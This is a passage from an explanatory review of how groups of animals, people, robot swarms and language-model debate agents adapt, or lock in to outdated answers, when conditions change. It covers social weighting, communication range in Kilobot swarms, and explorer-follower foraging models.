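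Individual memory did not help either. In one version, each member started from its own previous estimate and updated it with the new observation. Accuracy peaked lower and collapsed at a smaller social weight, presumably because a member's old belief adds further weight to the old answer.

### Switching faster than the group can follow

When the environment switched fast enough, average accuracy in Kong and colleagues' simulations fell below 0.5. The formula for stale votes in the break-even calculation can't give a result this low because it is based on random switches, under which an old vote is at worst useless. Regular switches can make old votes misleading. If each state lasts T steps and a group needs L steps to respond, the group is wrong for L steps out of every T, so it is wrong more often than right once L is more than half of T.

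A group can also fall into lock-in without changing its behaviour if the noise increases. The social weight that gave the best accuracy when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.67 caused lock-in when the standard deviation was 2.24. A group well adapted to clear conditions could therefore stop responding when visibility gets worse. This makes lock-in harder to avoid by choosing a sensible social weight, because that weight depends on the noise, on how often the environment changes and on who is connected to whom.

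### How a member breaks away

A group can't switch to a new answer until one of its members does. If all k of a member's neighbours are sending the old answer, their messages add up to −k, and the member's estimate is positive only if its own observation is larger than ωk. Suppose ω = 0.5, the true state is +1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent across steps. A member with four neighbours then needs an observation above 2, one standard deviation above the true state. This has a 15.9 percent chance of happening at each step, so it takes about 6 steps on average. A member with eight neighbours needs an observation above 4, three standard deviations above the true state, which takes about 740 steps on average.

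| Neighbours on the old answer | Observation needed | Chance per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 1 | 50% | 2 steps |
| 4 | above 2 | 15.9% | 6 steps |
| 6 | above 3 | 2.3% | 44 steps |
| 8 | above 4 | 0.13% | 740 steps |

Doubling the number of neighbours makes the wait more than a hundred times longer. If the environment switches every 250 steps, as in most of Kong and colleagues' simulations, the member with eight neighbours will usually still be waiting when the old answer becomes right again. (In those simulations the noise was larger and consecutive observations resembled each other, so the waits there differ.)

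A group of 512 members with eight neighbours each is large enough that one member breaks away from the old answer about every one and a half steps. But members have no memory, so a lone dissenter almost always returns to the old answer at the next step. The change spreads only if the dissenter's brief switch leads others to switch too. When one of a member's eight neighbours has switched, the messages add up to −6 instead of −8, and the observation the member needs in order to switch drops from 4 to 3, which is still rare. When each member has four neighbours, the chance that at least one of a member's neighbours breaks away in any given step is about one half. That lowers the observation needed from 2 to 1, and a member's own observation is above 1 half the time, so the group switches within a few steps.

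In the simulations, members with few neighbours did switch first, then those with an intermediate number, then those with the most. An obvious remedy is to give members fewer neighbours. Engineers have tried this with robot swarms that had failed to adapt.

### Ants, moving animals and neurons

The models so far are abstract, so Kong and colleagues built three more around particular biological systems. All three showed the same pattern, in which accuracy rose with social weight and then collapsed.

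One model simulates 50 ants choosing between two trails, only one of which leads to food at any time. The ants communicate by leaving a scent, called pheromone, on the trail they take. An ant's probability of choosing a trail depends on the square of the trail's attractiveness (plus a constant), so a small difference in scent produces a larger difference in traffic. Half the pheromone evaporates at every step, and ants lay somewhat less on the trail without food, but at high social weights the colony still stayed on the wrong trail. This shows that lock-in is possible on pheromone trails, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens to real ants.

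In another model, each animal chooses its heading with a ring of 128 simulated neurons, each tuned to one direction. A single parameter determines whether the ring averages the directions it receives or picks one group of them and suppresses the rest. Accuracy collapsed at high social weights when the ring picked one group, which is a form of limited attention, but not when it averaged.

The third model gives the cleanest comparison because its two versions differ only in how the members of the group are connected. The members are neurons that together track whether a stimulus is present. When they were joined by chemical synapses, they signalled with all-or-nothing spikes, and above a critical coupling strength they kept firing after the stimulus had gone. When they were joined by gap junctions, which pass on voltage continuously, they tracked the stimulus at every coupling strength. This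 is good evidence that the coarseness of the spikes causes the failure to respond when the stimulus ends. The model does not imply that real brains get stuck in this way, because it leaves out the inhibition between competing groups of neurons that helps brain circuits reverse a decision.

### Whether evolution really produces unresponsive groups

Torney's result suggests that groups in nature should respond worse than they could. Hein, Rosenthal and colleagues (2015) reached a much more favourable conclusion the same year in *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations*. Torney and the biologist Iain Couzin co-authored both papers.

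Hein and colleagues simulated 500 fish-like individuals searching for moving patches of food. The movement rules came from experiments on golden shiners, a small schooling fish. An individual slows down where food is plentiful, speeds up where it is scarce and turns towards its neighbours. Three traits evolved: baseline speed, how strongly an individual adjusts its speed to food, and the distance over which it responds to others. As in Torney's model, selection acted only on individuals.

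The evolved populations followed the moving food closely. When a patch moved on, the individuals at its trailing edge sensed less food, sped up and turned towards those still on the patch. Average fitness was more than five times that of populations without social behaviour. The baseline speed evolved to just above the point where a scattered population suddenly condenses into dense groups. This transition has hysteresis too, but the individuals' response to food carried them across it, so groups formed on good patches and broke up elsewhere.

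Hein's model differs from Torney's in several assumptions, the most important of which is probably what members learn from one another. In Torney's model, a neighbour's choice may only copy other choices. In Hein's, an individual slows down in response to the food it measures itself, so a crowd remains a fairly reliable sign of food however strongly its members attract each other. Neighbours' positions also carry graded information, which is less prone to lock-in than yes-or-no choices, according to Kong and colleagues' results.

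The models also differ in what could evolve. Torney's had a single evolving trait, and selection pushed it too far. Selection favoured a great deal of social behaviour in Hein's simulations too, where the distance over which individuals responded to others rose almost to the maximum the program allowed. But their speed and sensitivity to food evolved as well, which kept them responsive to their surroundings.

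The favourable result was weaker when food patches were eaten quickly. When 100 individuals could eat a patch in about five steps, neighbours' positions were a poor guide to where food would be next. Selection for social behaviour was then much weaker, and speed and sensitivity kept increasing without levelling off.

The two results are less contradictory than they look because the studies used different standards of comparison. Hein and colleagues compared the evolved populations with asocial ones and with populations whose traits they had changed substantially. Torney and colleagues compared their evolved populations with the best the group could have done. In the worked example above, members who copy too much are right 88.6 percent of the time, which is well below the group's best but well above the 67 percent that a member achieves alone.

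A later model suggests that movement in space is not enough to prevent over-copying. In *Collective predator evasion*, Klamser and Romanczuk (2021) simulated a predator attacking schools of prey and let how strongly the prey align with their neighbours evolve. The predator caught the fewest prey when alignment strength was about 0.9, the value at which a disordered swarm starts moving in a common direction. Selection on individuals brought alignment strength to about 4.4, whether the population started at 0, 5 or 10.

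The gap between an alignment strength of 0.9 and the evolved value of 4.4 exaggerates the problem. At 0.9, the predator caught few prey because of the school's loose, changing shape, not because of how the prey reacted to it. The share of prey that survived because they fled is a better measure of responsiveness, and it was highest at an alignment stronger than 0.9 but still clearly below 4.4. Klamser and Romanczuk explain the remaining overshoot by noting that only targeted prey can die, so an individual gains more by following fleeing neighbours early and never becoming a target than by being good at escaping once targeted. Prey that ignored their neighbours while escaping would not face this conflict and would stay responsive.

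Over-copying can also occur without yes-or-no messages. In *Accuracy, rationality and specialization in a generalized model of collective navigation* (Mann, Bailey and Codling, 2024), animals travelling towards a distant target repeatedly average their own reading of its direction with the headings of everyone in the group. The weight on an animal's own reading that is best for the individual is always lower than the weight that is best for the group, but the loss can be small. Suppose ten animals travel together and read one another's headings with 30 percent of the error they make in reading the target. By the paper's equations, selfish animals give their own reading a weight of under 3 percent, when nearly 6 percent would be best for the group. Their typical error is then 0.16 of the error from a single reading, compared with 0.14 at best. However, the target never moves in this model,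 so it leaves out the harm of responding late.

Together these models are fairly strong evidence that individual selection favours too much copying among unrelated animals. The evidence for near-total unresponsiveness is weaker, because that result depends on coarse messages. It is also weaker for ants and honeybees, because their colonies consist of close relatives, so selection can favour workers that improve the colony's accuracy at the expense of their own.

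### A test with people

*Conformity and Group Performance* (Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment that shows the effect of a high social weight when everyone receives the news at once. In it, 240 students chose repeatedly between two buttons, either alone or in groups of three that decided by majority. Each choice gained 7 points or lost 5. For the first 60 rounds, one button gave 7 points with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.7. The first button's probability then dropped to 0.5 without notice, so the other button was the better choice for the last 40 rounds.

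After every round, all members saw the result of the group's choice and what the other button would have earned, so the transmission delay was close to zero. In half of the groups, the researchers raised the social weight by giving members a point for voting with the majority and taking away two for voting against it.

| Condition | Correct choices before the change | Correct choices after the change |
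|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 63% | 54% |
| Individuals shown all past results | 70% | 60% |
| Groups without payment for agreement | 69% | 54% |
| Groups paid for agreement | 79% | 37% |

Groups paid for agreement chose correctly most often before the change and least often after it. Even at round 100 they were right only about half the time. Their advantage before the change could have been due to chance, but their larger drop afterwards was statistically significant. Individuals who could see all past results did not show this drop, so better memory probably does not explain it.

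Members' individual votes show how the delay arose. Soon after the change, a member who disagreed with the other two was right more than 60 percent of the time. Yet being outvoted influenced a member's next choice more after the change than before in groups paid for agreement, and less in groups that were not. Abofol and colleagues found this long adoption delay among people who all had the same fresh evidence.

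The experiment tests the effects of a high social weight but doesn't explain how groups come to have one. The payment for agreement continued after the change, so a member who saw that the other button was now better still lost points by voting for it alone. Groups that weren't paid for agreeing recovered about as well as individuals did. The effect may be much smaller in groups that don't punish dissent, though many human groups do in some way.

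### Ignoring neighbours after a mistake

Kong and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles what the unpaid groups did. Aplin, Sheldon and McElreath had found that wild songbirds copy one another's choice of feeding site but stop when copying gives poor results. Kong and colleagues gave their simulated members a similar rule. In a social mode, a member uses its neighbours' messages as before, and in an asocial mode it relies only on its own observations. Each member occasionally finds out whether its latest choice was right, and it switches modes whenever it learns that the choice was wrong.

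They tried this in a network where members had eight neighbours on average and a weight of ω = 4, which would normally guarantee lock-in. At each step a member had only a 2 in 10,000 chance of receiving feedback, which amounts to about once every 20 switches of the environment. All members began in the social mode, and at first the group was unresponsive. As members discovered mistakes, more of them turned asocial, and after about 4,250 steps the group was following the environment. Accuracy no longer collapsed at high social weights, although its peak was slightly lower than without the rule.

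The asocial members supply the group with fresh information, and the social members benefit most from it. The social members' messages ended up carrying more information about the environment than those of the asocial members, because the social members could again pool observations without obscuring the new ones. The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to find the right social weight in advance, since that weight varies so much with conditions.

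The rule assumes that members sometimes learn for certain whether they were right. A foraging bird does, because it either finds food or doesn't, but an animal that flees may never know whether the threat was real. The group also recovered slowly, catching up only after the environment had switched about 17 times. Kong and colleagues fixed the rule in advance instead of letting it evolve. If social members do better than asocial ones, a member that never left the social mode would probably do better still, as long as enough others left it. Selection could then undo the remedy, just as it raises c in Torney's model. Engineers don't have this problem, because they can program every robot in a swarm to follow the rule.

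## The view that fewer communication links help

Engineers can also choose how far each robot's messages carry, and so how many others it receives messages from. In Kong and colleagues' model, members with few neighbours were the first to abandon an outdated answer. Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *When less is more*, found a similar advantage in real robots. A swarm of 50 kept up with changes in its surroundings when messages reached only 10 centimetres, but did not do so reliably when every robot could communicate with every other. Information spread fastest in the fully connected swarms, but they failed to act on it, so faster communication does not explain the advantage.

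### Choosing among sites that change

The robots have to agree on the best of n sites in their environment, a task engineers call the best-of-n problem. A swarm watching a forest fire, for example, might have to agree on the spot that most urgently needs firefighters. In this version of the problem, the sites also appear, disappear and change in quality, and the robots don't know in advance how many there are.

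The robots were Kilobots, which are about 3 centimetres wide and move at about 1 centimetre per second. A robot can measure a site only from within 20 centimetres. Each measurement has a standard error of 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, so a robot that measures two sites once, one of quality 0.8 and the other of quality 0.7, will rank them correctly about 76 percent of the time. Each robot can remember the location and quality of only the site it currently considers best.

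Every half second, the robot votes for that site with a probability equal to the quality it measured. A site of quality 0.8 therefore gets more votes per supporter than one of quality 0.6, much as scout bees dance longer for a better nest site. The vote contains only the site's location, so a robot that adopts the site has to go there and measure it before it can vote. The trip takes time but stops one robot's bad measurement from spreading.

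Every two seconds, a robot draws one message at random from those it has received. This is the voter rule, a standard model of how opinions spread. The robot changes its opinion only if the message names a different site from its own, and it can do so in two ways. Under direct switching, it adopts the other site immediately. Under cross-inhibition, which engineers adapted from honeybees, it only drops its own opinion. It stops voting but keeps drawing messages, and heads for whichever site the latest one names. When it reaches a site, it measures the quality and commits to it. Cross-inhibition prevents a swarm from remaining split between two equally good sites.

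A swarm in full agreement would never change its mind by voting alone, because every message would name the same site. Talamali and colleagues therefore added two alternative rules for robots that come across a new site while wandering about:

- Under the compare rule, a robot considers the new site only if it measures at least 0.05 better than the robot's current one. It then switches with a probability equal to the new site's quality.
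- Under the resample rule, a robot makes no comparison. It considers any new site with a small fixed probability, usually 1 percent, and then switches with a probability equal to that site's quality.

The compare rule made swarms adapt faster. The resample rule needs less computation, but its fixed probability has to suit the environment. At 0.01 percent, simulated swarms rarely adapted in the time available, and at 40 percent they could remain undecided between similar sites.

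### How a large majority drowns out better news

A robot that has received messages from m others has a 1/m chance of reading any given one. If one sender has found a better site, the robot has a 25 percent chance of reading that sender's message when there are 4 senders, and a 2 percent chance when there are 49.

A longer range also gives the informed robot more listeners, which offsets each listener's lower chance of drawing its message the first time. On average, one listener draws it, whether there are 4 listeners at 25 percent or 49 at 2 percent. But under cross-inhibition, that message only makes the listener drop its old opinion. To adopt the new one, the listener has to draw the informed robot's message again, with the same probability. With m listeners, the expected number of converts is therefore m × (1/m)², or 1/m, if the informed robot keeps its opinion for both draws and all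 robots vote equally often.

| Senders each listener hears | Chance of reading the informed robot's message | Chance of reading it twice running | Expected converts among all listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 25% | 6.3% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 49 | 2.0% | 0.04% | 0.02 |

The real odds are worse in a large crowd. A robot without an opinion keeps drawing messages until it settles on a site, usually the one most of its neighbours favour. The informed robot is also unlikely to keep its opinion for long, because every robot it hears from supports the old site and the first message it reads resets it.

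A short communication range gives an informed robot some protection from the influence of others. If 50 robots are scattered at random over one square metre and each can hear others within 10 centimetres, a robot has about 1.5 others in range on average, and none about a fifth of the time. An informed robot can then keep its opinion for a while, and when it does meet another robot, there is often no third one nearby to contradict it.

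Talamali and colleagues describe the contest with a set of equations. Let x be the share of the swarm committed to the new site, which has quality q_x, and y the share still committed to the old one, which has quality q_y. S is the number of robots, P_e the chance per unit time that a robot comes across a site, and P_m the chance that it comes within range of a particular other robot. For the compare rule with direct switching,

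dx/dt = P_e q_x y + q_x x · P_m S y/(1 + P_m S y) − q_y y · P_m S x/(1 + P_m S x).

The first term counts robots that discover the new site themselves, the second counts those recruited by informed robots, and the third counts informed robots that the majority persuades to switch back. The two fractions come from ecology, where they describe a predator that can eat only up to a certain rate, no matter how much prey is around.

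While informed robots are rare, each one recruits others at a rate of at most q_x, however many are in range. The majority converts it back at a rate of about q_y P_m S, which keeps growing as more robots come into range. For qualities of 0.8 and 0.7, the two rates are 0.4 and 0.7 when P_m S is 1, and 0.73 and 7 when P_m S is 10. New discoveries have to make up the difference. If they can't, a second stable state appears in which the swarm is locked in to the old site. With 50 robots, qualities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the paper's standard constants, the equation gives a lock-in threshold at a communication range of about 12 centimetres, where only two or three robots are in range. Small swarms can still escape lock-in by chance, because random fluctuations are larger relative to their size.

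The equations also explain why a swarm that already has a good site is harder to move. Its robots vote more often, so a new site has to be better by a wider margin. The simulations confirmed this, although no individual robot follows a rule requiring a wider margin. Talamali and colleagues point out that this can be useful when changing sites takes a lot of resources.

### Fifty robots and many simulated ones

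In the robot experiments, all 50 Kilobots started committed to a blue site of quality 0.6, and then a red site of quality 0.8 appeared. In one run documented step by step, a few robots had found the red site after one minute, and the whole swarm had agreed on it by the tenth minute. The red site disappeared after 20 minutes, and the swarm returned to blue. After 40 minutes, the blue site's quality dropped to 0.4 and a green site's rose to 0.6, and the swarm moved to green.

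Talamali and colleagues compared the two ranges on the first of these changes. They counted a run as a success if red's share averaged above 80 percent over the last ten minutes. With a range of 10 centimetres, the swarm succeeded in all six runs with real robots and in all 100 detailed simulations. In six other runs, each robot could hear the whole swarm, and the swarm did not switch to red reliably. Kilobots can't transmit that far, so an overhead control system sent each robot the number of others supporting each site. The robot used these numbers to simulate receiving one message at random, which kept the voter rule the same at both ranges. Six runs per range is a small sample, but the simulations showed the same difference.

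The disappearance of the red site was an easier problem. Robots that passed the empty spot measured a quality of zero and stopped voting for it, so the red site soon had no active supporters. The honeybees on the island in Maine also had to respond to a site that had got worse, which may partly explain why they changed course within an hour. A swarm finds it harder to leave a site that is still as good as before when a better one appears.

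In simpler simulations, with 100 runs per setting, the researchers varied the communication range and the number of robots in a fixed area. The swarm had to move from a site of quality 0.7 to one of quality 0.8. It became less likely to do so as either the range or the number of robots grew, since both increase the number of neighbours each robot can hear. When every robot could hear every other, no swarm of more than 10 robots moved to the better site.

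Very short communication ranges slowed adaptation because robots seldom met. Adaptation was fastest at an intermediate range, which the researchers relate to two thresholds in the average number of neighbours. Below one neighbour, robots are mostly alone. At about 4.5 neighbours, the links begin to join most of the swarm into a single network.

Fewer links helped under both the compare and the resample rule, and also when robots followed the majority of the messages they received instead of picking one at random. In another set of simulations, 50 robots started with two poor sites, and new sites appeared at regular intervals until there were nine. Each new site was better than all the others by 0.1. The swarm moved to the newest site in almost every case.

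### Faster news and slower change

Talamali and colleagues also followed individual discoveries, in 1,000 simulated runs for each setting. They timed each run from when one robot found the better site until either 80 percent of the swarm supported it or no robot still did. With a long communication range, most discoveries died out, though those that caught on did so quickly. With a short range, discoveries spread slowly but rarely failed. These times include adoption as well as transmission, and they cover only the successful runs, which makes the long range look better than it was.

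Cutting links lengthens the transmission delay but shortens the adoption delay. In a fully connected swarm, news of a discovery can reach every robot within seconds. With a communication range of 10 centimetres, it has to pass from robot to robot or travel with a robot that needs about 100 seconds to cross the arena. However, robots that hear the news at this range also hear fewer others contradicting it, so they adopt it sooner. In the fully connected swarm, the adoption delay could last for the rest of the experiment, so the total response lag was shorter at the 10-centimetre range.

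Having fewer links is worthwhile only if members have to give up an opinion. If robots only need to pass on an undisputed fact, Talamali and colleagues recommend a long communication range. An alarm in a school of fish is a similar case if false alarms are rare.

How much the robots needed to communicate depended on the noise in their measurements. Without noise, swarms whose robots never communicated always adapted, and they adapted faster than any others. This agrees with the break-even formula, in which a member that is always right has a break-even lag of zero. With noise, robots that didn't communicate could not agree on the best site, but robots with a short communication range could at every noise level tested. Long ranges prevented adaptation regardless of the noise.

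### Recruits who are slow to vote

The 1/m chance of being heard can't be the whole explanation. Consider a fully connected swarm in which a robot immediately takes up the site named in the message it draws and immediately starts voting for it. Each change adds or removes one informed robot, and additions are more likely than removals in the ratio q_x to q_y, because informed robots vote more often. With qualities of 0.8 and 0.7, the ratio is 8 to 7. The standard formula for such a random walk gives a single informed robot in a swarm of 50 a chance of

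(1 − 7/8)/(1 − (7/8)^50) ≈ 0.125

of eventually winning over everyone. One discovery in eight would therefore succeed, and since robots would keep finding the better site, the swarm would soon switch even though each robot hears 49 others.

Reina, Njougouo and colleagues (2023) simulated a similar case in *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making*. In their simulation, 500 fully connected agents chose between two options, one 10 percent worse than the other, and only 100 agents favoured the better one at the start. The group settled on the better option when each agent copied a single random vote, but on the worse one when each followed the majority of votes. According to the paper's equations, majority-following agents choose the better option only if more than about 47 percent of them favour it at the start.

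Dense links therefore cause lock-in only when something else also favours the majority. In the Kilobot swarm, this was probably the delay between receiving a message about a site and voting for it, because a recruit had to travel to the site first and kept receiving messages from the majority on the way. Talamali and colleagues' equations predict lock-in under direct switching too, but their simulations used only cross-inhibition.

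In *The Hidden Benefits of Limited Communication and Slow Sensing in Collective Monitoring*, Aust, Talamali and colleagues (2022) varied this waiting time directly. Their simulated Kilobots moved over a floor of blue and yellow tiles and had to agree on the more common colour. All 50 began committed to blue, although yellow now covered more of the floor. A newly recruited robot sampled the floor at regular intervals, without having to travel anywhere first, and voted more often as it gathered positive samples. The researchers could therefore lengthen or shorten the delay by changing the number of samples or the time between them. They counted a swarm as having adapted if more than 70 percent of its robots favoured yellow over a five-minute period.

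With 15 samples taken four seconds apart, a recruit needed a minute to complete its estimate, and swarms with a long communication range adapted less often than swarms with a short one. As recruits completed their estimates faster, this disadvantage gradually disappeared, because well-connected robots could pass on the new opinion before the majority converted them back. An engineer can therefore shorten the adoption delay either by cutting links or by making recruits vote sooner.

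Surprisingly, in the same simulations, swarms whose robots had few neighbours adapted more often when each robot sampled more slowly, partly because the measurements were better. If yellow covers about 53 percent of the floor, an estimate from 15 independent samples has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, far more than the 5-point gap between the two colours. With 60 samples, the error is half as large.

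Aust and colleagues separated measurement error from sampling time by giving the robots estimates with a fixed amount of noise. Without noise, slow sampling no longer made a difference. With plenty of noise, it still helped, even though it no longer improved the estimates. They could not explain this because their equations contain no noise. A robot that finishes noisy estimates more often may also switch opinion by mistake more often, and a robot with few neighbours has few others to correct it. The tile experiments were all simulations, so real robots may behave differently.

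Fewer links can also help when the options don't change. Reina and colleagues found that sparse networks chose the better of two options more often than dense ones, although having fewer links made decisions somewhat slower in most of their networks. In rings where each agent was linked only to its nearest neighbors, groups with the fewest links were more accurate and faster. These results cover only a group's first decision, so they don't measure how quickly it would give up that choice later.

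### When fewer links do harm

A robot that hears from fewer neighbours still measures sites just as well. Animals may differ, because they often use the same eyes to watch their neighbours and to look out for danger. Rahmani and colleagues studied this case by simulating 625 animals moving through a field of dangerous spots. Each animal could pay attention only to the k nearest objects, whether neighbours or dangers. If it noticed it was too close to a danger, it turned away and ignored its neighbours until it was clear. Otherwise it aligned its direction with theirs. One animal in ten also knew which way the group should travel.

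With a small k, the flock kept to its course very well. Accuracy was scored on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the intended direction. When dangers were common, a flock whose members each attended to one object scored 0.66, although only 1.3 percent of them knew the direction. A flock whose members each attended to 24 objects scored 0.62, although all of them knew it.

The flock with a small k stayed on course partly because it did not notice the dangers. Animals that moved together were so close that neighbours took up all their attention, and they rarely learned of a danger from others. With k = 2, fewer than 10 percent were watching a neighbour that was turning away from a danger, compared with about 55 percent with k = 24 when dangers were dense. When k was below about 12, animals in the flock avoided dangers less well than animals that ignored one another.

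The trade-off remained when animals that noticed a danger could signal it and take over their neighbours' attention. It disappeared only if an animal always noticed a nearby danger, however many neighbours it had. Limiting the number of neighbours is therefore safe only if members keep enough attention for their surroundings. The dangers in Rahmani and colleagues' simulations stayed in place, but a flock that overlooks a fixed danger would presumably overlook a new one too. In Kong and colleagues' model, limited attention instead did harm because members listened only to the most extreme messages.

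Mann (2021), in *Collective decision-making under changing social environments among agents adapted to sparse connectivity*, gives a different reason not to cut too many links. In this model, agents choose one at a time between two options. Each combines its own noisy evidence with the earlier choices it can see, using the rule that maximizes expected payoff when agents see only a few others. Mann then varied how many others the agents could see without changing the rule.

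In groups of 50 to 200 agents adapted to seeing five others' choices, the average payoff rose and then fell as the agents saw more choices. The best number of links per member grew with the square root of group size. An agent with few links sees choices that are nearly independent, so each adds information. When agents have many links, most of the choices they see are responses to the same earlier ones, but they still treat them as separate evidence. Members of Torney and colleagues' simulated groups made the same mistake.

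Mann's agents each chose only once, and the connections changed while the options stayed the same, so the model can't be used to measure a response lag. It does show that a group can lose accuracy by having too few links as well as too many. Agents that had adapted to seeing one, five or ten others used almost the same rule, and they behaved identically once Mann let them all see 20. This suggests that a group's behaviour can change as soon as its connections do, even if its members' rules stay the same.

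Talamali and colleagues suggest that robots with fresh information from the environment could temporarily shorten their communication range, so that the majority is less likely to sway them. The other robots could keep a long range and agree quickly. The researchers have not tested this approach. Engineers would not have to fix one range in advance, but each robot would need to track how old its information is.

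### Debates among language models

Developers of AI systems have also begun to cut links, mainly to save computation. In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Ten agents have 90 one-way links if each reads all the others, but only 20 if each reads two. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes these sparse layouts from chains, in which each agent builds on the one before it, and from stars, in which one agent collects all the answers.

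According to *PEAR* (2026), Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that sparse debates can match or exceed the performance of fully connected ones at a much lower cost. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) describes a later system that chooses the links during the debate, based on how confident the agents are, how much they disagree and how reliable they have been. Such careful selection may be unnecessary, since *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compares elaborate methods with giving each agent a few different peers at random, and reports that the random method makes sparse debate more cost-efficient.

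*PEAR* describes the benefits of debate on knowledge and reasoning tasks, whose correct answers do not change between rounds. These benefits are evidence that a group can pool answers well with few links, but they give little indication of how fast it would drop an outdated answer. To test that, researchers would have to change the facts partway through a debate and count the rounds until most agents revised their answers.

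Some failures in ordinary debates suggest that agents could take a while to correct their errors. *PEAR* cites work by Tian and colleagues showing that errors which build up over the rounds can mislead agents later in the debate, and a finding by Zhu and colleagues that debates stall mainly because the agents' viewpoints are too alike. Fewer links would not fix the second problem if all the agents had started from the same outdated information, since none of them would have better information to share.

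## The view that a mix of explorers and followers helps

Cutting links protects fresh information only if some member has it. Collecting it can leave a member worse off when conditions look bad, and if every member avoids doing so, the group won't find out that conditions have improved. Kim, Kilpatrick and Josić (2026), in *Daring few, patient many*, therefore propose a division of labour in which a few explorers keep sampling the environment even when it leaves them worse off, while the other members wait for good prospects. Explorers shorten the wait before any member notices the change, a part of the response lag that comes before transmission and adoption.

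### One belief for the whole group

In the model, N members share a home and forage at one site, where conditions switch between good and bad with probability ε per step. At each step, a member either makes a trip or stays at home. Each trip uses up a fixed amount, λ, and brings back a reward of 1 with a probability that depends on conditions. The members share the proceeds. In the standard setting, N is 100, ε is 0.1, λ is 0.62, and a trip succeeds with probability 0.8 in good conditions and 0.2 in bad ones. A trip therefore gains 0.18 on average in good conditions and loses 0.42 in bad ones.

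Everyone sees how many of the returning foragers succeeded. All members therefore hold the same belief g, the probability that conditions are good. To update it, they first apply Bayes' theorem to the results. With these numbers, each success multiplies the odds of good conditions by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each failure divides them by 4. The members then allow for the chance that conditions are about to switch. If u is their belief after seeing the results, their belief for the next step is

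g = (1 − ε)u + ε(1 − u),

which is 0.1 + 0.8u at ε = 0.1. However clear the results are, the belief stays between 0.1 and 0.9.

A member with belief g expects a trip to return 0.8g + 0.2(1 − g) − 0.62, which simplifies to 0.6(g − 0.7). Apart from what the group might learn from it, a trip is worth making only if g is at least 0.7.

### A group that never goes out again

Suppose all 100 members use a threshold of 0.7. In good conditions everyone forages and about 80 succeed. When conditions turn bad, only about 20 succeed, the belief falls to 0.1 in one step, and everyone stays home.

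From then on the group has no results to learn from, so its belief changes only because conditions may have switched. The belief rises from 0.1 to 0.18, 0.244, 0.295 and so on towards 0.5. Each step multiplies its distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2ε = 0.8, the same factor by which old votes lose their value in the break-even calculation. The belief never reaches 0.7, so the group never forages again, even though good conditions return after ten steps on average.

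Members in this case have no evidence at all, and neither faster messages nor fewer links would provide any. This problem differs from lock-in, where members observe evidence against the group's decision.

A group can also be too bold. If all 100 members forage at every step, they always know the conditions, but each loses 0.12 per step on average. If they all foraged only in good conditions, each would gain 0.09 per step, the maximum possible in the model.

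### Turning a planner's orders into thresholds

To find the best compromise, Kim and colleagues imagine a central planner who has the same information as the members and decides how many of them to send. The planner wants the highest average reward over the long run. The best choice satisfies a Bellman equation, the standard equation for decisions whose effects extend into the future:

V(g) + ρ = max over a of { 0.6a(g − 0.7) + Σ V(g′) p(g′ | g, a) }.

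Here a is the number of members sent, and ρ is the group's long-run average reward per step. V(g) measures how much better or worse than average the expected future reward is from belief g, and p(g′ | g, a) is the probability that the belief moves to g′ after a trips. The first term in the braces is the immediate return, which is negative below 0.7. The second term includes the value of what the foragers learn, so the planner may send a few members even when they will probably lose by going.

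Because the planner never sends fewer members when the belief rises, private thresholds can replace its orders. Member n's threshold is the lowest belief at which the planner would send at least n members, and member n goes out whenever the shared belief is at or above it. Suppose the planner of a group of ten sends nobody below 0.2, one member from 0.2, two from 0.4 and all ten from 0.7. One member then gets a threshold of 0.2, one gets 0.4 and eight get 0.7. At any belief, the same number of members go out as the planner would have sent, and none of them needs to know anyone else's threshold.

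In University of Colorado Boulder's *Can leaderless societies get stuff done?* (2026), Kilpatrick says the models with and without a coordinator "behave identically". The researchers derived the leaderless model's thresholds from the coordinator's choices, so the match is less surprising than it sounds. This result proves that a suitable set of thresholds exists, but a real group still has to acquire one.

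Kim and colleagues started with a population of identical members and found that selection on the whole group's returns could produce the right mix of explorers and followers. Selection on individuals could work against that mix, because explorers bear the burden of trips that benefit everyone. If members kept their own returns, one that stayed at home and used the explorers' information would do better than the explorers. Torney and colleagues found a similar conflict over copying, and close kinship should again weaken the conflict in ants and honeybees.

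Permanent differences between members may not be necessary. Members could all follow the same rule, each going out at random with a probability set so that the expected number of explorers matches the planner's choice. Kim and colleagues prove that this comes close to the best policy in very large groups. In smaller groups, the number of explorers would vary noticeably. If the planner wanted eight explorers from a group of 100, random choice would usually send between five and eleven.

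### Why large groups need proportionally fewer explorers

The cost of exploring grows in proportion to the number of explorers, but the value of each extra result shrinks. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the chance that the results of a explorers point the wrong way falls roughly as e^(−0.223a). A mistake, on the other hand, costs a large group more, because more members stay at home in good conditions or go out in bad ones. An extra explorer is worth sending as long as N·e^(−0.223a) is above some constant, so the best number grows as

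a ≈ ln N / 0.223 ≈ 4.5 ln N,

or by about ten explorers for every tenfold increase in group size.

The appendix of the paper includes a simplified planner who considers only the present step and the next one. Solving that version for the standard setting at a belief of 0.5 gives these numbers:

| Group size | Explorers worth sending | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
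| 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 26 | 0.26% |

The full planner also includes benefits further in the future, which can justify more explorers. In small groups, it makes everyone an explorer. Kilpatrick suggests that human groups may follow the same pattern, with half of a small team exploring but only a few people in a large field. This is speculation, because the model was built for foragers who share everything they find.

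The same simplified planner shows how a group of 100 resumes activity after a period of bad conditions. It sends nobody out when the belief that conditions are good is 0.1 or 0.18, but sends five when the belief reaches 0.244. If conditions are good by then, there is a 74 percent chance that at least four of the five succeed, which raises the belief to 0.86 or more and sends everyone else out at the next step. If conditions are still bad, the chance of four or more successes is only 0.7 percent. Three successes raise the belief to 0.55, which is enough to justify further exploration but not enough for the cautious majority to go out.

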